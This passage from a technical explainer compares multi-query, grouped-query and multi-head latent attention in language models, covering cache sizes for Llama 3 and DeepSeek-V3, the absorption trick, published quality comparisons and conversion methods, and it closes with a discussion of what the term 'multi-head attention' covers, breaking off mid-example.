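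These results have some weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. Five of the seven tasks use ROUGE, a crude measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The paper doesn't compare the converted GQA model with one trained from scratch. The converted models also had 5% more training than the multi-head model, which may have raised their scores slightly. All the models were encoder-decoders, while most language models today are decoder-only.

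MQA was also unstable in training, which the average scores don't show. When Ainslie and colleagues trained several T5-Large models with MQA from scratch, the training loss spiked frequently, and the models diverged (their error grew out of control) as soon as the researchers fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs. MQA models converted from multi-head ones were more stable, but their results still varied so much that the researchers averaged three runs on the unstable tasks. The converted GQA models seemed stable, and the researchers did not investigate the cause of MQA's instability further. Other teams have trained MQA models from scratch successfully, so the instability can't be inherent in MQA, but it was a good reason to prefer GQA.

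### Llama's settings and the size of the cache

Meta's first Llama models used multi-head attention. In Llama 2, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, switched to GQA, while smaller ones kept multi-head attention. All three sizes of Llama 3 use GQA with eight key-value heads. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives faster inference and a smaller cache as the reasons, and lists GQA among a few small modifications to Llama 2, although the 70B Llama 2 model already used it.

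The number of query heads grows with the size of the model, but the number of key-value heads stays at eight. The heads are 128 wide in all three sizes, so the cache per token, at 2 bytes per number, comes to:

| Llama 3 model | Layers | Query heads | Query heads per key-value head | Cache if multi-head | Actual cache | Cache if multi-query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 32 | 4 | 512 KiB | 128 KiB | 16 KiB |
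| 70B | 80 | 64 | 8 | 2,560 KiB | 320 KiB | 40 KiB |
| 405B | 126 | 128 | 16 | 8,064 KiB | 504 KiB | 63 KiB |

With the number of key-value heads fixed, the cache per token grows only with the number of layers. The 405B model has nearly six times as many parameters as the 70B model, but its cache per token is only 1.6 times as large. Ainslie and colleagues had instead recommended keeping the ratio of key-value heads to query heads constant as models grow. During training, Meta split each layer of the 405B model over eight chips, which gives each chip one key-value head, though the Llama 3 report doesn't give this as the reason for using eight key-value heads.

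For the 70B model, the cost per token falls from 2.5 MiB under multi-head attention to

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

or 320 KiB. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from 335.5 GB to 41.9 GB. Together with 140 GB of weights, that fits on three H100s instead of six. Reading the cache once takes about 12.5 milliseconds at the speed of one chip's memory, compared with 100 before. With a single key-value head, the cache would be 5.2 GB and reading it would take 1.6 milliseconds.

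With eight key-value heads, the weights account for more of the memory traffic than the cache until about 427,000 tokens are cached in total, compared with about 53,000 under multi-head attention. This limits how much further MQA could reduce the traffic. For one user with a text of 128,000 tokens, going from eight key-value heads to one would save 37 GB of the 182 GB read per step. The saving would be much larger for a busy service with many long conversations, where the cache makes up most of the traffic.

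GQA also reduces the number of parameters. In the 70B model, the key and value matrices of each layer have an eighth of the entries that multi-head attention would need, which saves about 9.4 billion parameters over the 80 layers. A designer can use the saved parameters elsewhere, as Shazeer did when he widened his feed-forward sub-layers.

The savings are smaller in work that doesn't depend on the cache. Figliolia, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Convolutional Attention*, set out how much arithmetic each design needs for training and for processing a prompt. For a text of $S$ tokens and a model of width $E$, an attention sub-layer with multi-head attention needs about

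$$8SE^2 + 4ES^2$$

operations. The first term comes from the four projection matrices. The second comes from comparing queries with keys and averaging the values. If each key-value head serves eight query heads, the first term falls to $4.5SE^2$ and the second doesn't change, because every query head still makes all its own comparisons. For the 70B model and 128,000 tokens, the total falls by only 5%. Llama 3's training did benefit in another way. Meta split very long training texts over several chips, each of which had to collect the keys and values from the others. GQA made these much smaller than the queries, so sending them took a negligible share of the time.

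### What sharing costs in quality

The experiments of 2019 and 2023 used old designs and, in Shazeer's case, tiny models. More recent studies have trained decoder-only models from scratch with each kind of attention. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, did this at four model sizes, training the smallest on 100 billion tokens and the others on 50 billion. They measured the loss on new text. A lower loss is better, and a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 1% in perplexity.

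| Parameters | Query heads | Key-value heads in GQA | Multi-head loss | GQA loss | MQA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 6 | 3 | 2.903 | 2.918 | 2.929 |
| 1.2 billion | 12 | 4 | 2.530 | 2.536 | 2.573 |
| 2.5 billion | 18 | 6 | 2.389 | 2.397 | 2.408 |
| 6.3 billion | 32 | 2 | 2.319 | 2.354 | 2.304 |

At the three smaller sizes, perplexity increases in the expected order. It is about 1% higher with GQA than with multi-head attention, and 2 to 4% higher with MQA. This roughly agrees with the 1% gap for MQA in Shazeer's language models.

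At 6.3 billion parameters the order changes, and MQA has the lowest loss, followed by multi-head attention and then GQA. This is weak evidence that MQA is better for large models. A model with two key-value heads can do anything that a model with one can do, by making the two identical, so a lack of capacity can't explain why GQA did worse than MQA. Chance, or training settings that happened to suit one design, seems a better explanation. The 6.3-billion-parameter models were also trained on only about 8 tokens per parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama 3 405B. The GQA results don't isolate the effect of model size either, because the number of query heads per key-value head ranges from two in the smallest model to 16 in the largest.

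Figliolia and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models for longer, on 300 billion tokens. They kept the parameter counts equal and gave GQA a cache a quarter the size of multi-head attention's. Both designs had a loss of 2.297. On five benchmarks of common sense and basic science, GQA averaged 57.2% and multi-head attention 58.2%. Half of that difference comes from one benchmark, the harder of two sets of school science questions, so the difference is weak evidence that GQA harms performance in ways the loss doesn't measure.

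Several studies comparing GQA with its main alternative, multi-head latent attention (MLA), have conflicting results. MLA caches one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, trained models of 2.9 billion parameters and found that GQA did worse than MLA, with a perplexity of 14.139 against 13.727 and an average accuracy of 57.89% against 58.75%. Tripathi, Kumar and Khan (2026), in *Grouped Value Attention*, found that GQA did better at 350 million parameters, scoring 44.36% against 43.88% over three training runs each. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, GQA had the lower loss at two of the four sizes and MLA at the other two.

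Each of these four papers introduces a new kind of attention that has to match or beat GQA, among other designs, so the researchers had less reason to find the best settings for GQA than for their own design. None of the models tested has more than 6.3 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have over a trillion. The studies still indicate that moderate sharing raises perplexity by only about 1% or less, and that using a single key-value head usually raises it more and less predictably.

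GQA still stores a separate key and value for each group. Tripathi and colleagues tried using a single vector for both, which halves the cache again, but the training loss stayed above that of ordinary GQA for the whole run. They attribute the higher loss to using one vector both to make the token easy to find and to carry the content that the model retrieves. They had more success when they stored only the value and computed a separate key from it for each query head.

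### Which open models share heads

The survey by Tan and colleagues includes an inventory of 59 language model releases, most of them open, up to 22 September 2026. Multi-head attention in its original form has almost disappeared from this inventory. The last release listed with it is Google's Gemma 1, from March 2024. Some sizes of Gemma 1 used MQA instead, and no other release is listed with MQA. A few entries say only "full attention" without giving the number of key-value heads, so a few newer models could still use either design.

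GQA is widely used. Among the releases of 2026, K2-Horizon, the MiniCPM5-2B family, Mistral Medium 3.5 and MiniMax-M2 use it in every layer and let each token attend to all the preceding text. Other models combine GQA with further ways to shrink the cache. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses GQA in all 70 of its layers, but in 60 of them each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and its larger version with 2.4 trillion parameters, only every fourth layer uses GQA. The other layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache.

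Tan and colleagues also looked at eleven of the highest-scoring open models in September 2026. Four are listed with GQA: K2-Horizon, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the two Qwen models. Two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, build on MLA, and the other five use various sparse, compressed or mixed designs. GQA, at three years old, is therefore still good enough for some of the strongest open models. The ranking can't show which kind of attention is best, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

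## Multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek models

GQA saves memory by making groups of heads share keys and values. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) gives every head its own keys and values, but caches one short latent vector per token in place of them. The model can derive all the keys and values from this vector. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced MLA in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024 and kept it in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) sets out the whole design in eleven equations.

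### From token vector to output

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and every head has a width of 128. The token vector $h_t$ at position $t$ has 7,168 numbers. The attention sub-layer first compresses it to 512 numbers, which form the latent vector:

$$c_t = W^{DKV} h_t$$

(The vectors here are columns, so each matrix stands to the left of its vector.) Every head $i$ has two matrices of its own, which expand the latent vector into a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

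$$k^C_{t,i} = W^{UK}_i c_t, \qquad v_{t,i} = W^{UV}_i c_t$$

The keys and values for all 128 heads total 32,768 numbers per token, but they can't contain any information that wasn't in the 512 numbers they are computed from. Training sets the compression and expansion matrices along with the model's other weights, so it also determines which information the compression keeps.

Nothing so far depends on where the token stands in the text. Position comes from an extra key of 64 numbers, which the sub-layer computes directly from the token vector and then rotates with RoPE:

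$$k^R_t = \mathrm{RoPE}(W^{KR} h_t)$$

All 128 heads share this positional key. Each head's full key is its own content key $k^C_{t,i}$ followed by the shared positional key, for a total of 192 numbers.

The queries also have a content part and a positional part, but each head has its own version of both. DeepSeek also compresses the queries, to 1,536 numbers, because this saves memory during training, though it doesn't affect the cache.

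$$c^Q_t = W^{DQ} h_t, \qquad q^C_{t,i} = W^{UQ}_i c^Q_t, \qquad q^R_{t,i} = \mathrm{RoPE}(W^{QR}_i c^Q_t)$$

The rest is ordinary softmax attention over the tokens up to position $t$:

$$o_{t,i} = \sum_{j \le t} \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q^C_{t,i}\cdot k^C_{j,i} + q^R_{t,i}\cdot k^R_j}{\sqrt{128+64}}\right) v_{j,i}$$

Each head adds its content score and position score before the softmax, so it still has a single set of attention weights. An output projection $W^O$ combines the heads' results, as in multi-head attention. The cache stores only $c_t$ and $k^R_t$, a total of 576 numbers per token per layer.

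### Absorption

At every decoding step, the new queries must be compared with the keys of all earlier tokens, which the cache doesn't contain. Expanding all the latent vectors again would take 512 × 32,768, or about 17 million, multiplications per token and layer. For a text of 128,000 tokens, an H100 running at full speed would need about a quarter of a second to do this for each new token.

A change in the order of multiplication makes the expansion unnecessary. The content score of an earlier token $j$ in head $i$ is

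$$(q^C_{t,i})^{\top}\left(W^{UK}_i c_j\right) = \left((W^{UK}_i)^{\top} q^C_{t,i}\right)^{\top} c_j$$

On the left, the matrix expands the latent vector into a key, while on the right its transpose multiplies the query. Each head has one new query per step, but there may be 128,000 latent vectors, so transforming the query takes much less computation. The transformed query has 512 numbers and can be compared directly with the cached latent vectors. Engineers call this absorption because the query side absorbs the key-expansion matrix.

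A tiny example shows that the score stays the same. Suppose the latent vector is $(3, 1)$ and the expansion matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key is then $(5, 1)$, and its score with the query $(2, 1)$ is 2 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 11. Applying the transposed matrix to the query instead gives $(2, 5)$, whose dot product with the latent vector is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11.

Something similar works for the values. If $a_j$ is the weight of token $j$, then

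$$\sum_j a_j W^{UV}_i c_j = W^{UV}_i \sum_j a_j c_j$$

so the sub-layer can average the latent vectors first and expand only the average. It does this once per head, however long the text is.

Engineers could also multiply the query-expansion and key-expansion matrices together in advance, but the product is larger than the two matrices combined. In one head of DeepSeek-V3, it has 786,432 entries, while they have 262,144 in total. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, simulated chips that either load the stored product or recompute it at each step. Recomputing was faster, except on chips with unusually little arithmetic power for their memory bandwidth. DeepSeek's own inference code, as Liu and colleagues describe it, multiplies the query by one matrix and then by the other, so it never has to load or compute the product.

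### Why position needs its own key

Absorption would fail if DeepSeek applied RoPE to the whole key, as Llama does. Let $R_t$ be the rotation for position $t$. The score would then be

$$(R_t\, q_{t,i})^{\top}\left(R_j W^{UK}_i c_j\right) = q_{t,i}^{\top}\, R_{j-t}\, W^{UK}_i c_j$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends on the distance between the tokens. This rotation comes between the query and the expansion matrix, so applying the matrix to the query requires applying the rotation too, and the transformed query is different for every distance.

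In the tiny example, suppose the distance turns the key $(5, 1)$ through a right angle, to $(-1, 5)$. The score is now 3. To get this score from the latent vector $(3, 1)$, the transformed query has to be $(1, 0)$ instead of $(2, 5)$, and a token at another distance would need a different query. Computing a new query for every cached token takes as much work as expanding every key. Preparing a merged matrix for every distance isn't practical either, because distances can run to 128,000 tokens, as *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out. The model could store the rotated keys of all the heads, but that would put 16,384 numbers per token and layer back into the cache.

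DeepSeek's separate positional key avoids the problem. The content keys aren't rotated, so the query can absorb their expansion matrix. The positional key is rotated, but it doesn't come from the latent vector and needs no expansion, so the cache can store it already rotated. All the heads share this key, so it takes up only 64 numbers, compared with 8,192 if each of the 128 heads had its own.

Because the heads share one positional key, they no longer have separate representations of a token's position, which Figliolia and colleagues count as a weakness of MLA. The shared key also made it easier to extend DeepSeek-V3 to longer texts. After training the model on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek raised the limit to 32,000 and then 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE's angles, and needed to apply it only to the positional key.

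### Two ways to run the same weights

Absorption lets the same trained weights run in two forms. In the expanded form, the layer has 128 heads, each with its own keys and values. In the absorbed form, all 128 query heads read one shared entry of 576 numbers. That entry is the latent vector followed by the positional key, and its first 512 numbers also serve as the value.

| | Expanded form | Absorbed form |
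|---|---|---|
| Query heads | 128 | 128 |
| Keys per token | 128, with 192 numbers each | 1, with 576 numbers |
| Values per token | 128, with 128 numbers each | 1, with 512 numbers |
| Multiplications per query head and earlier token | 320 | 1,088 |
| Main use | Training and prefill | Decoding |

In exact arithmetic, both forms give the same output. Liu and colleagues describe decoding in the absorbed form as "MQA-style", and Figliolia and colleagues call it MLA's "MQA-mode". (Whether the term "multi-head" fits both forms is a separate question.)

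The better form depends on how many new tokens the layer processes together. The absorbed form needs 3.4 times as many multiplications to compare a query with an earlier token and retrieve its content, but it avoids expanding the cache. With a long cache, the two forms need equal arithmetic at about 170 new tokens. Decoding usually adds one token at a time to each conversation, so the absorbed form needs far less arithmetic. In training and prefill, thousands of queries use each key, so the expanded form needs less.

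The absorbed form uses one latent vector for both content keys and values, while Shazeer's MQA stores a separate key and value of ordinary head width. As described earlier, Tripathi and colleagues got poor results when they used one vector as both key and value. MLA probably avoids this problem because its latent vector is much wider than a head. Each head needs 128 numbers for its content key and 128 for its value, and it can draw on different parts of the 512-number latent vector for each.

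The absorbed form also makes much better use of the chip. For each cached token and layer, it reads 1,152 bytes and performs about 279,000 operations, or 242 per byte. Multi-head attention performs one per byte, and keeping an H100 busy would take 295. These figures cover only the cache, but each decoding step must also read the model's weights. Geens and Verhelst found that with a single conversation, MLA's attention layers were still limited by memory on all the commercial chips they considered, though less severely than multi-head attention layers.

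MLA doesn't reduce the computation attention needs in training or prefill. In the expanded form, its keys are longer, so each query head needs 320 multiplications per earlier token, compared with 256 in multi-head attention with heads of the same width. MLA's projection matrices are smaller, however. Geens and Verhelst count 174 million parameters per layer in DeepSeek-V3's attention, leaving out the positional parts, and 470 million for multi-head attention with the same dimensions. About two-thirds of the 174 million are in the output projection, which MLA doesn't compress.

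### What the cache costs

Multi-head attention with DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads would store 32,768 numbers per token and layer, or 57 times as many as MLA. At 2 bytes per number, MLA's cache comes to

$$61 \times 576 \times 2 = 70{,}272 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, or about 69 KiB. That is roughly half as much as for Llama 3 8B, which has about an eightieth of the parameters. The number of heads doesn't appear in the calculation, so adding heads to an MLA model doesn't enlarge its cache.

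An 80-layer model like the one in the earlier examples, with entries of the same size, would need

$$80 \times 576 \times 2 = 92{,}160 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, which is exactly 90 KiB. This puts MLA between GQA and MQA:

| Attention (80 layers, 64 query heads) | Numbers per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 16,384 | 2,560 KiB | 335.5 GB | 100 ms |
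| GQA, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 320 KiB | 41.9 GB | 12.5 ms |
| MLA | 576 | 90 KiB | 11.8 GB | 3.5 ms |
| MQA | 256 | 40 KiB | 5.2 GB | 1.6 ms |

With MLA, the model's 140 GB of weights and one conversation of this length would just fit on two H100s, whereas GQA needs three. For a single user, MLA would reduce total memory traffic per step by only about 17% compared with GQA, though a busy service would again save much more.

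MLA can use more memory per chip than GQA when the heads are split over several chips. With eight chips and eight key-value heads, GQA stores one key-value head on each chip, which takes 40 KiB per token. MLA's latent vector serves all the heads, so every chip needs a complete copy, which takes 90 KiB per token. MQA has the same problem, and giving each chip different conversations helps in both cases. Liu and colleagues instead propose a variant of MLA with four smaller latent vectors, which four chips can divide between them. They report that it decodes 2.8 times as fast as MLA.

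### Does the compression harm quality?

DeepSeek's V3 report describes MLA's performance only as comparable to that of multi-head attention. For DeepSeek-V2, the company had found that MLA did better in a direct comparison. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) call that result surprising in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, since forcing keys and values through a narrow latent vector can only remove information. They suspect that the separate positional key explains the improvement, but DeepSeek didn't publish an experiment that tests the key on its own. GQA did worse than multi-head attention in DeepSeek's tests, according to a summary by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka.

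Comparisons by other teams are less favourable to MLA and less consistent. In Figliolia and colleagues' billion-parameter models, MLA had a loss of 2.321, against 2.297 for both multi-head attention and GQA, which makes MLA's perplexity about 2.4% higher. But MLA averaged 58.2% on their five benchmarks, the same as multi-head attention and a percentage point more than GQA.

The other studies described earlier disagree even on whether MLA or GQA performs better. Liu and colleagues found about 3% lower perplexity with MLA than with GQA, Tripathi and colleagues got better results with GQA, and O'Neill and colleagues' results were evenly split.

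Differences in set-up may explain some of this. Figliolia and colleagues gave MLA the same number of parameters as multi-head attention and a quarter of the cache, whereas DeepSeek compresses the cache much more. They also argue that a compact design like MLA is more useful in a mixture-of-experts model, where the parameters it saves can go to the experts. DeepSeek's models use mixture of experts, but the billion-parameter models in the test didn't.

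How well MLA works may also depend on model size. Raschka reports hearing from colleagues that it works well only in large models, above very roughly 100 billion parameters. This is hearsay, and Liu and colleagues' result at 2.9 billion parameters counts against it, but the models in the independent tests are all too small to settle the question. The evidence is consistent with MLA raising or lowering perplexity by 2 to 3%, so its small cache is a stronger reason to choose it than any gain in quality.

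### Rewriting GQA as MLA

In *TransMLA*, Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) set out to prove that MLA can represent everything GQA can, and more, with a cache of the same size. They applied the idea to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of that model has 28 query heads and four key-value heads of width 128, so its cache holds 512 numbers for keys and 512 for values per token in each layer.

In GQA, seven query heads use the same key, which is equivalent to giving each of them a copy. The copying can take place in the weights instead. If the key matrix $W_K$ contains a block of columns for each of the four key heads, one can repeat every block seven times to get a larger matrix $W'_K$, which produces 28 keys directly. This matrix has 3,584 columns, but at most 512 of them are independent, because the rest are copies. Linear algebra then guarantees that it is the product of two thinner matrices:

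$$X W'_K = \left(X W^a_K\right) W^b_K$$

Here $X W^a_K$ has 512 numbers per token, and $W^b_K$ expands them to 3,584. This is MLA's compression followed by its expansion, and the cache stays the same size as before. The same steps work for the values.

*TransMLA* chooses the two matrices using singular value decomposition, a standard factoring method. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes a simpler way that needs no calculation. It uses GQA's original key and value matrices for the compression, and each head's expansion matrix selects the numbers that belong to its group.

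MLA cannot in general be converted to GQA with the same cache size. An expansion matrix in MLA can give all 28 heads different keys, each a different mixture of the 512 cached numbers. In GQA, the seven heads in a group share the same keys, so there are at most four different ones.

The proof leaves out RoPE, which is an important limitation. GQA models such as Llama and Qwen rotate their whole keys, so an exact MLA version would have to rotate the keys after expanding them, which rules out absorption. The proof also gives keys and values separate latent vectors, but this matters less because one can join the two vectors into one.

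Greater expressive power doesn't guarantee better results after training either. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the original and converted Qwen models on the same data, changing only the key and value weights. The converted models had a lower training loss and did better on maths and code. But when the researchers expanded the model with identity matrices instead of singular value decomposition, it scored 82.11% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 81.96% for ordinary GQA. Both versions of the converted model can represent the same functions, so most of the improvement must come from a better starting point for training.

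### Converting trained models

Companies that have already trained a GQA or multi-head model would like MLA's small cache without retraining from scratch. Rewriting the model exactly in MLA form doesn't shrink the cache, because the keys are rotated. They have to remove most of the rotation, compress the unrotated keys and values, and retrain the model briefly.

Ji and colleagues published the first method of this kind, MHA2MLA. RoPE treats a key of 128 numbers as 64 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. MHA2MLA keeps the rotation only for the eight pairs in each head that contribute most to the attention scores. In a model with 135 million parameters, choosing pairs this way lowered the average score on common-sense benchmarks by 0.5 points, while choosing the slowest-rotating pairs lowered it by 6.5.

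The method then joins the unrotated part of the key matrix to the value matrix and uses singular value decomposition to approximate both with a single compression matrix and an expansion matrix. Compressing keys and values together outperformed compressing them separately by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Finally, the whole model goes through a short period of further training. For Llama 2 7B, Ji and colleagues used 6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 2 trillion in the original training. (Ainslie and colleagues had used 5% to convert T5 to GQA.) The results depend on the size of the new cache:

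| Llama 2 7B, reduction in cache | Average on six common-sense benchmarks | LongBench (long texts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 27.4 |
| 68.75% | 59.5 | 27.1 |
| 81.25% | 59.6 | 26.3 |
| 87.5% | 59.0 | 24.4 |

The common-sense score in the first row comes from the unconverted model after the same extra training, so the comparison is fair. The losses are small until the cache shrinks to an eighth of its original size, when the LongBench score drops by three points. Smaller models lost more when the cache was cut by 81.25%, with the average common-sense score falling by 2.4 points at 135 million parameters and by 0.6 at 7 billion. Ji and colleagues see a possible scaling law, but their two smallest models already used GQA and had less redundancy to remove, so size may not be the only cause.

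A later version of *TransMLA* also handles RoPE and converts models into a format that runs on DeepSeek's software. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) reported that they removed 93% of Llama 2 7B's cache and made the model ten times as fast with texts of 8,000 tokens. The model produced meaningful text straight after conversion, and after training on 6 billion tokens it performed comparably to the original on benchmarks.

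The further training is essential for long texts. Wang, Xie and Ji (2026), in *MLAfication*, converted Llama 2 7B with TransMLA, removed 68.75% of the cache and tested the model without further training. Its average on common-sense benchmarks, which use short questions, fell only from 59.9 to 58.2, but its score on LongBench, which uses long texts, fell from 27.4 to 1.3. They suggest that removing much of the rotation makes it harder for the model to tell positions apart, which matters more in long texts.

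Another obstacle is that many newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, compute each key and then normalise it by dividing it by its average magnitude. The divisor depends on the fully expanded key and differs from token to token, so the query can't absorb it. DeepSeek avoids the problem by normalising the latent vector before caching it. Wang and colleagues replace the varying divisor with a constant that they measure on sample texts for each key-value head and layer. In one head of Qwen3-8B, the constant changed by less than 2% between texts of 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, so the approximation seems reasonable.

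Wang and colleagues also reduce the computing resources needed for retraining. They update only the weights that produce queries, keys and values, and train the converted model to reproduce the original model's probabilities for each next token. The updated weights make up 1.6% of the parameters in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The results still show a trade-off between speed and quality. At DeepSeek's size of 576 numbers per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B's cache shrinks by only 43.75%, because GQA had already reduced it to 1,024. The LongBench score falls from 32.7 to 31.4, and a busy server handling long texts produces 1.45 times as many tokens per second. With 192 numbers, it produces three times as many, but the score falls to 28.0. GQA models gain less from conversion than multi-head models, and compressing them further lowers quality noticeably more.

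### Which other developers use MLA

Wang and colleagues list several large models by other developers that have used MLA from the start, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5 series. These companies evidently considered MLA good enough for their most capable models, even though the published comparisons on small models are inconclusive. DeepSeek kept MLA in V3, the reasoning model R1 and V3.2, but DeepSeek-V4 has a different design.

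## Does "multi-head attention" cover the variants?

Almost everyone in the field would call Llama 3 a transformer, but a short argument seems to show that it isn't one:

1. A transformer must contain multi-head attention.
2. Multi-head attention gives every head its own keys and values.
3. Llama 3's attention layers don't give every head its own keys and values.
4. Therefore, Llama 3 is not a transformer.

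The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each premise looks plausible. The usual encyclopedia definition of a transformer requires multi-head attention. The claim about keys and values comes from the 2017 formula, where each head $i$ has its own matrices $W_i^K$ and $W_i^V$. In Llama 3 70B, 64 query heads share eight sets of keys and values.

The same argument gives odd results for other models. The smaller Llama 2 models use multi-head attention and the 70B model uses GQA, so only the smaller ones would be transformers. The version of T5-XXL that Ainslie and colleagues converted to GQA would also count as a transformer, but only because they kept multi-head attention in its encoder. A definition can have odd results and still be correct, though. The more serious problem is that "multi-head attention" may mean different things in the first and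 second premises.

### Three readings of the term

On the strict reading, multi-head attention is the 2017 formula and nothing else. Each head has separate query, key and value matrices.

On the several-heads reading, multi-head attention is any layer with several heads, each of which gets its own attention weights by comparing its own queries with keys. The heads may share keys. This reading excludes a layer whose heads all use the same queries and keys and differ only in their values. Those heads would all have the same attention weights, so the layer would amount to one head with a very wide value.

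On the family reading, "multi-head attention" covers the 2017 design and whatever people have derived from it, much as "piano" covers uprights and grands.

| Design | Strict reading | Several-heads reading | Family reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQA | No | Yes | Yes |
| GQA | No | Yes | Yes |
| MLA | Only in part | Yes | Yes |

MLA is harder to classify. Compressing a token vector and then expanding it for one head is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix from a restricted set, so each head's content keys and values nearly fit the 2017 formula. But DeepSeek normalises the latent vector between the two steps, and all the heads share the positional key.

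The strict reading is also probably stricter than most people who use it intend. The formula does not include RoPE, so taken literally it excludes the first Llama, even though that model has separate keys and values for every head. A strict reader can avoid this by treating position separately and requiring only the separate matrices. This is reasonable, but it already allows a small variation from the formula.

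The argument about Llama 3 is much weaker once we separate these readings. Under the several-heads reading or the family reading, multi-head attention doesn't have to give every head its own keys and values, so that premise is false. Under the strict reading the premise is true, but then the claim that every transformer must contain multi-head attention would exclude most current language models. Somebody would have to argue for that claim, because it no longer just summarizes what people mean by "transformer". The argument looks convincing because readers tend to accept the claim about transformers in a loose sense and the claim about keys and values in the strict one.

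The looser readings have problems too. The family reading gives the desired answers mainly because it doesn't specify how far a design can move from the original and still be a member. Linear attention also descends from multi-head attention, so someone would still have to decide whether it counts.

The several-heads reading is more definite, but it also has hard cases. Tan and colleagues describe Talking-Heads Attention, where learned matrices mix the heads' scores before the softmax and their weights after it. Such a layer still has several sets of attention weights, but no head computes its set alone. They also describe Cross-Layer Attention, which takes sharing further than GQA. Some layers reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer and compute only their own queries and attention weights. The several-heads reading easily covers this variant.

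### How people use the term

Shazeer introduces MQA as "a variation of" multi-head attention and, in the conclusion of the same paper, calls it "an alternative to" multi-head attention. These descriptions can both be right, because "multi-head attention" has a wide sense that includes MQA and a narrow one that doesn't, and people switch between them without noticing. Similarly, decaf is a variety of coffee, and cafés also offer it as an alternative to coffee.

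Shazeer's description of MQA, in which "the different heads share a single set of keys and values", fits the several-heads reading better than the strict one. He still calls them heads although they no longer have their own keys and values, so "head" here means something closer to a query with its own attention weights. The later terms "query head" and "key-value head" split the original notion of a head in two.

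Other researchers often add an adjective when they mean the 2017 design. DeepSeek compares MLA with "standard" multi-head attention, and Meng and colleagues write that "standard" multi-head attention needs equal numbers of query and key heads. Javidnia, Rouhani and Koushanfar (2025) call MQA a variation of the "traditional" mechanism in *Key, Value, Compress*, a survey of ways to shrink the cache. These adjectives suggest that the bare term is broad enough to need narrowing. The evidence is mixed, though, because the abbreviation MHA nearly always means the 2017 design, with or without an adjective. Papers that compare "MHA" with "GQA" in a table use the strict reading.

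Encyclopedias are no more consistent. An article on transformers may define them by multi-head attention, then describe MQA as a change to that mechanism and MLA as an alternative to it. If MLA is an alternative to multi-head attention, a model that uses only MLA is not a transformer by the article's own definition. Some textbooks instead use "self-attention" and "multi-head attention" as names for the same mechanism, which makes the number of heads irrelevant.

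Ainslie and colleagues refer to "generalized multi-query" models in the subtitle of the GQA paper. In that terminology, the 2017 transformer uses a kind of grouped-query attention.

Programmers don't agree on what the name covers either, even within one project. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, uses the strict reading. It defines its MultiheadAttention layer by the 2017 formula, with a separate key matrix and value matrix for each head. But torchtune, a library from the same project for adapting language models, uses a wider reading. Its layer has almost the same name but separate settings for the number of heads and the number of key-value heads. The documentation page, PyTorch's *MultiHeadAttention*, and the code, PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.attention*, both describe GQA as "a version of" multi-head attention and MQA as an extreme version.

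*Annotated LLama*, a notebook that goes through Hugging Face's widely used implementation of Llama, reproduces the code for the attention layer. The layer's one-line description is "Multi-headed attention from 'Attention Is All You Need' paper". Just above the layer is a GQA helper function that copies each shared key and value until there is one for every query head.

Labels in code are weak evidence of what a term means. Programmers hesitate to rename a layer because other programs may depend on the name, and a description written for one model can be left in the code for the next. The torchtune wording is better evidence because somebody wrote it to explain how GQA relates to multi-head attention. GQA might satisfy even the strict reading, since every head has a key and a value after Hugging Face's helper function copies them.

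### GQA as multi-head attention with copied weights

A tiny layer shows why the copying works. Take a text of two tokens with the vectors $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$, and an attention layer with two query heads of width 1 that share one key matrix and one value matrix:

$$W_1^Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2^Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^V = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

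The tokens' keys are 1 and 2, and their values are 10 and 20. The second token's query is 1 in the first head and −1 in the second. In the first head, the scores are 1 and 2, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is 17.3. In the second head, the scores are −1 and −2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 12.7. The heads attend mostly to different tokens, although they share everything except their queries.

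Now build an ordinary multi-head layer with the same query matrices, and give each head its own key and value matrix with the same numbers in it. Written side by side, the two heads' matrices are

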